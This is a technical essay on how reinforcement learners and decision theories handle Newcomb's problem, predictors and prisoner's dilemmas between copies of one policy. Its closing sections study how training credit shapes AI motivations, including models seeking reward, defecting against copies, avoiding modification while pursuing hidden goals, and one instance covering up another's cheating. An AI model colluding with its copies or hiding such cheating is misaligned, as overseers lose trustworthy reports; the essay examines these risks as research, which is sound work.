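- A predictor that tracks the act fills the opaque box exactly when the agent goes on to one-box.
- A predictor that reads the probabilities fills the box with probability *p*, whichever action the agent then draws.
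- A predictor that runs a copy lets the copy choose first, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes.

In all three cases the box is full with probability *p*, and the agent collects the extra 5 with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff is therefore

10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p.

The planning optimum is always to one-box, and the slope is +5. A planner has no reason to care which predictor it faces. A learner works from recorded choices and rewards, and how much of the slope these contain depends on the predictor. (As before, the figures for learners are calculations from their update rules unless an experiment is named.)

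### A predictor that tracks the act

Here one-boxing always gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5. Because the reward depends only on the action, the standard learners all learn to one-box. REINFORCE's average update is 10 − 5 = +5, which is the full slope. If the forecast is right only with probability α, one-boxing gives 10α on average and two-boxing gives 15 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.75.

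Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. Two underwater robots each face a leaking oil well and cannot communicate. Each robot loses 2,000 if both make repairs and 3,000 if neither does. If only one makes repairs, it loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. Whatever the other robot does, a robot loses 1,000 less by not making repairs. Whatever it does itself, it loses 2,000 less if the other makes repairs. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and the two amounts are in the same ratio as 5 to 10, so the threshold is again 0.75.

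The experimenters trained a SARSA learner and a learner that averaged its past payoffs, for 10,000 steps in each of 50 runs. SARSA never repaired when the accuracy was close to zero, always repaired when it was very high, and chose at random around 0.75, where the two actions have the same expected payoff. The averaging learner matched the switch that expected utility recommends even more closely.

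Meyer and colleagues describe the number they varied both as the accuracy of a prediction and as the probability that the other robot cooperates. Only accuracy fits the results, because if the other robot made repairs with a fixed probability regardless of what the learner did, refusing would earn the learner 1,000 more reward at every setting and no learner should switch to repairing. In a separate Prisoner's Dilemma version, where refusing dominates, the learners learned to refuse. They repaired instead when their reward was the sum of both robots' payoffs, since a repair then raises the total by 1,000 whatever the other robot does.

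A predictor can track the act if it has the agent's program and the seed of its random number generator, but it must also foresee the agent's exploration. Suppose it forecasts only the action that an ε-greedy learner currently favours. When the learner favours one-boxing but takes both boxes to explore, it finds a full box and collects 15, so two-boxing now has the higher recorded payoff. On exploratory moves, this predictor responds to the policy and not the act.

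### A predictor that reads the probabilities

In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so the agent's expected payoff is 5 + 5p. The slope of +5 is the sum of two effects. Raising p contributes −5 because the agent takes the second box less often, and +10 because the predictor fills the opaque box more often.

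REINFORCE multiplies each reward by the score of the chosen action, which is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. Its average update is

p · (1/p) · 10p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) · (10p + 5) = −5.

REINFORCE's gradient estimate omits the environment's reaction to the policy. It compares the rewards of the two actions under the same policy, and a fuller box raises both rewards equally. The learner therefore lowers *p*, its probability of one-boxing, wherever it starts, and ends up two-boxing. If it started at *p* = 0.9, its average payoff would fall from 9.5 towards 5 as it followed the estimated gradient. Using larger batches or subtracting a baseline from the rewards would not help, because both reduce the noise in the estimate without changing its average.

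An unreliable predictor makes the contrast with the robots clearer. Suppose a predictor with accuracy α fills the box with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α), so that α = 1 gives *p* and α = 1/2 gives a coin toss. The predictor's reaction then contributes 10(2α − 1) to the total slope, which is 20α − 15 and is positive when α is above 0.75, the same threshold as for the robots. The robots' learners changed their behaviour at that threshold, but this learner would two-box at every accuracy because REINFORCE's average update is always −5.

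### A predictor that runs a copy

Now suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and training records the copy's choice and the agent's own choice as two steps of one episode, crediting both with the final payoff. The two instances share an information set, so REINFORCE adds one score for each visit, as it did for the driver.

| Copy | Agent | Probability | Payoff | Sum of scores | Contribution to the average |
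|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | p² | 10 | 2/p | 20p |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | p(1 − p) | 15 | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) | 15 − 30p |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | (1 − p)² | 5 | −2/(1 − p) | 10p − 10 |

The contributions add up to +5, so the learner ends up one-boxing. Of this total, the agent's own choices contribute −5 and the copy's choices +10. The copy's score supplies exactly the term that REINFORCE missed when the predictor read the probabilities. If training discards the copy's choice, or gives it no credit for the agent's payoff, only the −5 is left and the learner two-boxes. (What this implies about whose reward the policy serves is a question for the next section.)

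Whether a value-based learner one-boxes depends on how it assigns credit. With Monte Carlo credit at every visit, the average return is 7.5 + 2.5p after one-boxing and 5 + 2.5p after two-boxing. One-boxing is better by 2.5 whatever the policy, so even a greedy learner settles on it. Q-learning instead favors two-boxing. The copy's choice brings no immediate reward and doesn't affect the next observation, so Q-learning gives both of the copy's actions the same value. At the agent's own choice, two-boxing yields 5 more, which makes it better by 2.5 when averaged over the two visits.

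| Predictor | REINFORCE: average update | Monte Carlo, every visit: lead of one-boxing | Q-learning: lead of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the act | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Reads the probabilities | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Runs a copy, training credits both choices | +5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Runs a copy, training credits only the real choice | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Even when the lead is negative, a greedy learner that never settles can cycle and still one-box most of the time, as the last section showed. The table covers learners that do settle. They one-box in the top row under every method, and in the third row only under methods that use complete returns.

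### Adding the missing term

The same missing term separates stable from optimal policies in performative reinforcement learning. Mandal points out that the test for stability ignores a rival policy's own effect on the environment. If the current policy one-boxes with probability *p*, the best rival always two-boxes and earns 10*p* + 5, because the boxes are still filled according to the current policy. The current policy earns 5 + 5*p*, which is 5*p* less, so it is stable only when *p* = 0.

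In Newcomb's problem, Mandal's guarantee of local stability implies two-boxing. The remaining gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

Basu and colleagues derive the gradient that an optimality-seeking learner would need. It has three parts:

- the usual score of each chosen action, multiplied by the action's advantage
- the rate at which each reward changes with the policy's parameters
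- the score of each transition, which is the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with the parameters, multiplied by the value of what follows

In Newcomb's problem, the usual part is −5. If the box's contents count as part of the reward function, the reward part is +10. If they count instead as a random transition to "full" or "empty", the transition part is +10, with scores of 1/p for "full" and −1/(1 − p) for "empty". The copy has the same scores in the table above, so a learner that knew how the predictor worked could make the same correction without a copy to observe.

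The paper's statement of the theorem contains a slip. It multiplies each transition's score by the advantage of the action just taken, but that advantage is the same whichever state follows, so the product averages to zero. The calculation works only if the score is multiplied by the value of the state that follows.

In practice, the learner has to know how the rewards and transitions vary with its own parameters, which it cannot learn from experience under a single policy. Basu and colleagues get explicit gradients by assuming a particular mathematical form for the environment's response. In their experiments, which ran for 1,000 rounds with 20 random seeds, their method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness. One of the two stability-seeking methods settled on a stable but poor policy. Its behaviour changed by less than 10⁻¹⁴ from round to round, but its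 average return stayed near 0. The experiments all used a gridworld, which Basu and colleagues describe as the only benchmark available.

### Comparing deployed policies

Chen and Huang avoid the need for a model of the environment's response. Their algorithm, published in October 2025, repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in which to shift the action probabilities.
2. Deploy two policies, one shifted slightly in that direction and one shifted the opposite way, and measure the return of each in the environment it produces.
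3. Divide the difference in returns by the distance between the policies to estimate the slope in that direction, and combine the estimates from many directions.
4. Move part of the way towards the policy that puts as much probability as possible on the action with the highest estimated slope in each state, while keeping every probability above a fixed minimum.

In Newcomb's problem, the shifted policies one-box with probabilities p + δ and p − δ. Their returns differ by 10δ, and dividing by 2δ gives +5, the correct slope.

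The guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions change at a bounded rate as the policy changes, that those rates themselves vary smoothly, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. Under these assumptions, the algorithm finds a point where the slope is nearly zero. For that point to be close to the global optimum, the bonus for randomness must also be large enough to outweigh the effect of policy changes on the environment. The algorithm then gets within ε of the optimum with high probability, after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about sixteen times as many evaluations, and each must be more accurate.

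The optimum in question is for the objective with the bonus included, and in Newcomb's problem the bonus can change the best policy substantially. After dividing the payoffs by 15 so that they lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, the condition holds only if the weight on the bonus is at least about 3.8. With that weight, the best policy one-boxes just 52 per cent of the time. The algorithm would work here with a much smaller bonus, because the payoff is a straight line in *p* and has no false peaks, but the theorem does not cover that case. Chen and Huang used a weight of 0.5 in their simulation, and their algorithm did better than repeated retraining whether or not the bonus was counted.

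### Learners that score whole policies

A learner can account for the environment's reaction more simply by treating each complete policy as one option and keeping an average payoff for it. Suppose it chooses among policies that one-box with probability 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and follows the chosen policy for a whole episode. The average payoffs tend towards 5, 6.25, 7.5, 8.75 and 10, so it learns to one-box. From the learner's point of view, the prediction now varies with its choice, because it is choosing a policy.

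This idea is older than the work on Newcomblike decision processes. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory describes existing reinforcement learners and leaves the question open. The paper lists some preliminary work, including the robot experiment, Albert and Heiner's 2001 evolutionary approach to Newcomb's problem, and a 2018 paper by Oesterheld whose title states its thesis, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. A learner that repeats whatever has earned the most reward will one-box if one-boxing has been correlated with full boxes. Whether full boxes are correlated with a single act or only with a whole policy depends on the predictor.

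Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent also scores whole policies, ranking each by its expected reward under the worst hypothesis it considers possible. The same formula applies to its Newcomb test, which has 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, with α defined as above. The act term is −1 and the reaction term is 10(2α − 1). They cancel at an accuracy of 0.55, which is why the agent switches there.

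| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Because the agent starts out knowing the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, it has only one hypothesis to consider, and its rule reduces to picking the policy with the highest expected reward. Its caution about worst cases therefore had no part in this result. An ordinary agent that scored policies would do the same.

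Nobody has yet shown this agent learning to one-box. In the tests where it learns from experience, the environment does not react to its policy. In one test, it chooses between two arms, and in "risky" worlds the higher-reward arm occasionally loses it 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky, its median regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safe worlds. When nearly all worlds were safe, its regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

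Scoring whole policies works only if the environment responds to the policy drawn for the episode, as Mandal assumes, and not to the mixture of policies. If the predictor knows only how often the learner draws each policy, the box is equally likely to be full whichever policy is drawn. A learner that compares the policies' averages then finds that always two-boxing earns 5 more than always one-boxing. This comparison again leaves out the predictor's reaction, this time to how often the learner draws each policy. The autonomous car that drives carefully on random days has the same problem, because other drivers respond to its overall habits.

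### Reasoning as if one might be the copy

An agent can also reason its way to one-boxing without any training, if it takes seriously the possibility that it is the predictor's copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this argument goes. (CDT is causal decision theory, and anthropics here means beliefs about which instance one is.)

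Suppose the boxes hold the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent. One-boxing is then better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the advantage is 2.5, the same as under Monte Carlo credit, because both calculations give half the weight to the copy's choice and half to the real agent's.

The argument extends to unreliable predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads, which makes it 75 per cent accurate. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being in the simulation, because tails produces two instances and heads only one. One-boxing is better by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,700. Multiplying by the expected number of instances, 1.5, gives $499,000, which is the difference between the planner's expected payoffs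 of $750,000 from one-boxing and $251,000 from two-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues then ask whether this works when the dependence on the agent's policy is more complicated. In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

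F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The same behaviour would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven instances, six of them inside Theodora's head. Dorothea gets 2 for defecting and 3 if Theodora cooperates, so the expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Three policies then pass the causal test:

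| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | A per-instance solution only |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | The worst policy available |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | The planning optimum |

As with the driver, the best plan passes the test, but so do bad ones.

A finite number of simulations can exactly reproduce how the environment depends on the agent's policy only if that dependence is a polynomial of a certain kind. For other smooth cases, Cooper and colleagues define a more general rule for beliefs. The agent's probability of being some part of the environment is proportional to how often that part acts times a weight for how strongly it responds to the agent's policy. They prove that if the dependence is differentiable, the policies that pass are exactly those from which no small change raises the expected payoff at a positive rate. This is the same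 KKT condition as before, except that the slope now includes the environment's reaction. An agent's belief that it may be the predictor's simulation therefore changes its causal reasoning in the same way that the missing term changes policy-gradient learning.

The agent's beliefs about whether it is a copy are harder to accept than the result, because the problem does not determine them. A predictor that runs one copy behaves just like a predictor that runs two and ignores the first, but the probability of being a copy is 1/2 with one copy and 2/3 with two. The recommended policy is the same in both cases. A causal decision theorist can also reject the benchmark of the "best plan", which here means the best policy to learn that one has. If the prediction were based on the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment could affect it, and causal decision theory would recommend two-boxing even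 as a plan.

The approach also fails outright when the predictor responds abruptly. In one example, a predictor has already poisoned an agent's wine if the agent's probability of drinking it is above zero. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and abstaining 0, so the best plan is never to drink. But an agent with this plan knows the wine is safe. Drinking would gain 1 if it is the real agent and make no difference if it is the predictor's simulation, because the real agent will not drink either way. Drinking therefore looks better, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can prevent this. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being the real agent, believes its choice then has its normal effect, and gives no probability to situations that cannot arise under its policy. They show that their results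 also require the agent and its simulations to randomise independently.

A softmax learner would do better with the wine than the causal reasoner does. Its probability of drinking never reaches exactly zero, so every bottle it tries is poisoned. On average, each update makes drinking less likely, and the learner's payoff approaches that of the best plan.

### When an overseer computes the reward

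So far the reward has been the money in the boxes. In practice, a person or program often assigns the reward by estimating how well things went. Oesterheld studies agents that choose whatever action will earn the highest score from such an overseer, and shows that the outcome can depend on how the overseer makes the estimate.

Suppose a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, with payoffs of 10 and 5. If the overseer sees the money, the score is the payoff, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it chooses. An evidential agent expects 9 from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. A causal agent treats the contents as fixed and two-boxes.

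If the overseer sees only the act, not the money, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent learns to choose. An evidential overseer treats the act as evidence about the box and awards 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. A causal overseer holds the probability of a full box fixed at *q* and awards 10*q* for one-boxing and 10*q* + 5 for two-boxing. Either kind of agent picks the act with the higher score, so it takes one box only under the evidential overseer.

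Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree that 9 and 6 are the accurate estimates, and disagree only about whether to use them in choosing. But the agent will choose using whatever scores it expects. To get it to take both boxes, as causal theory recommends, a causal overseer therefore has to award scores that misstate how well the agent has done.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have the overseer score actions before seeing their results. This makes the reward less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and its results, the designers have to make sure the overseer's decision theory agrees with the agent's.

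The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation, but the scores also affect a learner. With fixed scores of 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, REINFORCE's average update is +3 and it learns to one-box, even if the money alone would have taught it to two-box. This depends on the overseer treating the act as evidence. If the overseer knows *p* and the predictor reads *p*, the act gives no further information about the box, and even an evidential overseer would score two-boxing 5 higher. Scoring the whole policy at 5 + 5*p* would not help REINFORCE either, because both acts would earn the same score and the average update would be zero. The learner could then discover the advantage of one-boxing only by comparing policies.

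## Whose reward does the trained policy serve?

The absent-minded driver's two instances share one payoff, as do the instances in all the decision trees that Tewolde and colleagues study. A per-instance solution is therefore poor because the instances have failed to coordinate, not because one gained at the other's expense. The question of whose reward a policy serves arises only when the instances have separate rewards that can conflict.

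### Two copies with separate payoffs

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. Two instances of one policy choose at the same time, after the same observation, whether to cooperate or defect. Each collects its own payoff:

| This copy's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let *q* be the policy's probability of cooperating. Cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so cooperating is always worse by 1 + q. If training credits each choice only with the payoff of the copy that made it, REINFORCE's average update for each choice is −(1 + q). The policy ends at defection, and each copy gets 1. A value-based learner that keeps exploring and settles ends there too, because ratifiable play against a copy is an equilibrium of the game and this game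 has only one. (The figures for the copies are calculations from the payoffs unless an experiment is named.)

A planner who cares about only one of the copies would choose differently. That copy's expected payoff is

V(q) = 3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q²,

and its slope is 3 − 2q. The slope is positive for every *q* between 0 and 1, so the best policy is always to cooperate, which earns 3.

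The slope has two parts. Raising *q* makes this copy more likely to cooperate, which contributes −(1 + q). It also makes the other copy more likely to cooperate. The other copy's cooperation raises this copy's payoff from 0 to 3 if this copy cooperates, and from 1 to 5 if it defects, for an average gain of 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q. The two parts add up to 3 − 2q. A learner that credits each choice only with the chooser's payoff leaves out the second part.

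### Two readings of the same cooperation

It seems natural to describe the cooperating policy as selfish, since it maximises one copy's payoff. But an altruistic description fits equally well. Suppose an agent takes the other copy's choice as given and wants the sum of both payoffs to be as high as possible. If the other copy cooperates, cooperating raises the sum from 5 to 6. If the other defects, it raises the sum from 2 to 5. The average gain is

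q · 1 + (1 − q) · 3 = 3 − 2q,

which is the slope of one copy's expected payoff. The two agree because the game is symmetric. What this copy gains when the other cooperates is equal to what the other gains when this copy cooperates.

An agent that wants only its own reward, but treats its copies as choosing along with it, therefore cooperates at every value of *q*. So does an agent that reasons causally and wants reward for both copies, so an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart from their play in this game.

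Cooper and colleagues suggest a third reading. Their Dorothea is self-interested and reasons causally, but thinks she may be a simulation inside her twin's head. Similarly, an agent might care only about copy A's payoff and think it is equally likely to be copy A or copy B. Cooperating changes copy A's payoff by −(1 + q) if the agent is A and by 4 − q if it is B. The average is half of 3 − 2q, so this agent also cooperates.

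The match holds for small changes in the policy but can fail for large ones. In the earlier coordination game, matching on *a* gives a higher payoff than matching on *b*. An agent that values both copies' payoffs but considers only the causal effects of its own choice can stay at *b*, because switching alone would yield nothing. An agent that treats the copies as choosing together would switch to *a*. This difference shows how an agent reasons about its copies, but not whose payoff it wants.

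### A case that separates the readings

We can test whose reward an agent maximizes by telling it, before it chooses, that the other copy has already cooperated. This breaks the link between the two choices. An agent that maximizes only its own reward will defect, because it gets 5 instead of 3. An agent that maximizes the copies' total reward will cooperate, because the total is 6 instead of 5.

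The third agent, which cares about copy A but doesn't know which copy it is, also cooperates. If it cooperates, copy A gets 3 whichever copy the agent is. If it defects, copy A gets 5 if the agent is copy A and 0 if it is copy B, for an average of 2.5. Telling this agent which copy it is makes its behavior differ from the second agent's.

| What the agent learns before choosing | Wants its own reward, links the choices | Wants both rewards, reasons causally | Wants copy A's reward, reasons causally |
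|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The other has cooperated | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The other has cooperated, and the agent is A | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| The other has cooperated, and the agent is B | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A selfish agent would still look altruistic if it stuck to the plan it would have made before learning its position. Suppose chance decides which copy moves first, and the second copy sees the first one's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If the first cooperates and the second defects, they get 0 and 5, so an agent equally likely to be either copy expects 2.5. The selfish agent therefore plans to cooperate, and does. A test can rule out such an agent only if the agent was certain from the start to move second and the first copy did not base its choice on a prediction of the second's reply.

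The test also needs a learner that generalizes to new situations. For a learner with a separate entry for each observation, "the other copy has cooperated" is a new information set, where its behaviour depends on arbitrary starting values. Training it on that case would not help, because the credit rule would then determine its behaviour. It would learn to defect if credited with its own payoff and to cooperate if credited with the sum of both copies' payoffs.

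### Armstrong on belief and altruism

The same ambiguity arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that Beauty's bets depend on how she values her other awakenings, and that we can work them out without deciding what she should believe on waking. At each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks for the highest price she should pay.

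Suppose the price is *x* and Beauty wants the highest total for all her awakenings. She loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails, for an expected total of 1 − 3*x*/2, so she buys below £2/3. If she wants the highest average per awakening instead, the two gains on tails average to 1 − *x*. The expected average is then 1/2 − *x*, so she buys below £1/2. A thirder would ordinarily pay up to the first price, and a halfer up to the second.

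Selfish agents can end up at either price, depending on whom they identify with. Armstrong imagines two identical copies, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one of them, chosen at random, exists after heads. If Beauty identifies with her own body, she is indifferent to a heads world that contains only Snow White. She then loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so she buys at any price below £2/3. If she identifies with anyone who has her psychology, she counts the loss after heads whichever copy exists, so she buys only below £1/2.

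| What Beauty cares about | Buys below |
|---|---|
| A cause that all her copies share | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, identified by her body | £2/3 |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | £1/2 |

Five sets of values thus produce only two patterns of betting. Armstrong notes that one cannot infer beliefs from actions either, because causal thirders and evidential halfers generally act alike. An average altruist's price also depends on how many people she includes in the average. It is 1/2 if she counts only her copies, 4/7 if she adds one outsider, and about 0.65 if she adds ten.

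The results for selfish agents depend on the most disputable of Armstrong's principles. This principle requires agents to act alike in two problems if their linked choices lead to the same payoffs in both. Armstrong acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object, because the principle already seems to assume evidential reasoning.

Armstrong also explains how exact copies can have conflicting interests. Two nationalists may both put "my country" first and still want different things, because "my" refers to a different country for each. Similarly, two instances with identical weights could both follow the rule "maximise my reward" and be rivals.

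Experience might not correct an agent's belief about how its choice is linked to its copy's. If both copies in the prisoner's dilemma believe they will choose alike, they cooperate, and the belief comes true. If they instead believe they choose independently, they defect, and nothing they observe contradicts that belief. Armstrong calls such beliefs self-confirming linkings. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both copies to defect and therefore to choose alike.

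### How the credit rule fixes the total

A simple learner has no beliefs about its copies. Its average update depends on which payoffs training credits to which choices.

| Payoff credited to each choice | Average lead of cooperating | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser's own | −(1 + q) | Defect |
| The other copy's | 4 − q | Cooperate |
| The sum of both | 3 − 2q | Cooperate |

The second rule trains each instance to serve only the other, and each instance ends up with a payoff of 3. The designer may have written the same payoff table in all three cases.

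The simulated copy in Newcomb's problem is an extreme case because it collects no money. When training credits the copy's choice with the real agent's payoff, the copy acts only for the benefit of another instance, the real agent.

A discount factor can also determine how much an instance serves its successors. Suppose the copies play in sequence, each against the previous copy's choice, and collect their payoffs in turn. A choice then affects the chooser's payoff and the next copy's, so with discount factor γ the lead of cooperating is

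−(1 + q) + γ(4 − q).

If γ is below 1/4, the learner always defects, and if γ is above 2/3, it always cooperates. Between these values, it converges to cooperating with probability q = (4γ − 1)/(1 + γ), which is 2/3 when γ = 1/2. At γ = 0, the learner gives the next copy no weight, so it defects, just as the driver at γ = 0 always exits.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, so an episode need not be a single conversation. If work from many conversations earns one joint reward, training favours cooperation across them. A model's later report on its own mistakes might be rewarded separately from the work, in which case training can favour exposing those mistakes.

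When an overseer assigns the reward, the learned policy also depends on the overseer's decision theory, as Oesterheld showed for Newcomb's problem. Suppose an overseer sees only one copy's choice and counts only that copy's payoff. If the overseer treats the choice as evidence about the other copy, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 1, so the learner cooperates. If an overseer with the same values instead holds the other copy's behaviour fixed, defecting always scores higher, so the learner defects.

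*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an online study, is the clearest experiment on credit between copies. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a large language model, on 32 versions of the dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Kimi produced 16 answers to each prompt, and the experimenters graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. They then reinforced each answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group average.

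If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, which equals the group average, so nothing changes. Subtracting the average removes the benefit that the copies share. Kimi learned to defect within 70 training steps. Grading each answer by both players' combined points would have put cooperators ahead by about 0.93.

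The experimenters chose this scheme because it was an easy way to produce the effect they expected. Their result confirms that own-payoff credit can make a large model defect against its copies, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training contains anything similar.

### Myopic learners and an outer selection loop

Even when the credit rule counts only the present reward, a second selection process can lead a policy to favor reward in later episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a learner that played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowered its reward by 1/2 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating earned 0 per round, and always defecting earned −1/2. The learner used γ = 0, so each round was in effect its own episode.

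Plain REINFORCE almost never learned to cooperate. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They ranked the learners by their reward in the last round of each interval. With this change, many learners cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

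Within one learner, cooperating always earns 1/2 less than defecting in the same round. The outer loop instead compares whole policies, like the policy-scoring learners in Newcomb's problem. A learner that cooperates with probability *q* earns (*q* − 1)/2 per round on average, so more cooperative learners score higher.

Krueger and colleagues suspected that the outer loop could produce cooperation in two ways. It might judge learners over a longer period, or it might benefit because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. They tested each mechanism separately. An outer loop that used REINFORCE on the total reward of an interval produced cooperation only if the interval was longer than one round, which supports the first mechanism. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-round intervals, so a longer period cannot be the whole explanation.

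The test of the second mechanism had no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10 per cent exploration cooperated in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds in three of five runs. Its recent choices tend to be alike, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and gets a better average reward than it otherwise would. Under the game's payoffs, the learner's reward estimates for cooperating and defecting are equal when it changes its action half as often as it would if each choice were independent. This outcome is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem from the following year, which covers only learners that settle on a policy.

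To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner. Selection then no longer favoured cooperators, and cooperation fell almost to the level of plain REINFORCE, although it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and intervals of one round.

The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. The recommender's articles changed both what readers were interested in and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also produced faster and larger shifts in readers' interests. The effect appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

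These learners were very small, and the readers changed because the experimenters had built the simulation that way. The idea has since reappeared in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025), which treats an AI developer's repeated testing and retraining as a further selection process. Developers keep models that do well in these checks, so a behaviour can survive because it helps a model to be deployed, even if it earns no extra reward in training.

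### From "selected for" to "wants"

Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma learner has a single adjustable number, its probability of defecting. We can say whose reward its choices promote, but nothing in it could count as wanting that reward. In a larger model, a goal might explain the same behaviour and let us predict what the model will do in new situations. We would then need to ask how much we can infer about that goal from the training reward.

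Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against inferring a trained policy's goal from its reward. Turner says that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not represent reward. Turner uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A policy trained on the sum of two copies' payoffs might therefore have learned nothing more than to cooperate when it sees a certain kind of prompt. Turner later specified that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

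One reply is that such a method can still produce a network that plans internally, and that this inner planner might aim at reward. Another is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen computations that already aim at it. Turner has accepted the second point and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it unprompted.

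Mallen and Shlegeris approach the problem from the side of selection. In their model, a pattern of thought gains influence if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. They describe three kinds of motivation that can do equally well in training:

- a desire for reward, or for something closely tied to being selected
- a long-term goal that makes the model seek selection as a means
- a collection of narrower drives and habits that together produce highly rewarded behaviour

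A model trained with own-payoff credit could defect against its copies because it wants its own reward, because it is trying to avoid modification while it pursues something else, or because it has a habit of choosing whichever action is better against every possible reply. All three motivations would earn the same reward, so which one the model learns depends on other factors, such as its earlier training and which motivation is simplest to represent. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that training cannot reinforce behaviour the model never tries, which limits what selection can explain.

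A Redwood Research essay applies similar reasoning to the scope of a model's goals. An agent might seek the reward of the whole episode or only the return credited to its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, these two kinds of agent behave identically and training cannot favour either. They behave differently when different actions in an episode receive different credit. The essay also describes agents that try to score higher than other attempts at the same prompt. The method used on Kimi would favour such agents, because it reinforces only the difference from the group average.

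The scope could also be wider than an episode, since a model might count the reward of every instance that shares its weights as its own reward. Training penalises this only if helping another instance lowers the current one's reward. Suppose one instance cheats on a task, and another earns a reward for reporting it honestly. If the second instance pursues reward for both, it might cover up the cheating and lose its own reward, so training would discourage that behaviour. If instances never affect each other during training, the narrow and wide goals lead to the same actions, and we cannot distinguish them from the reward record.

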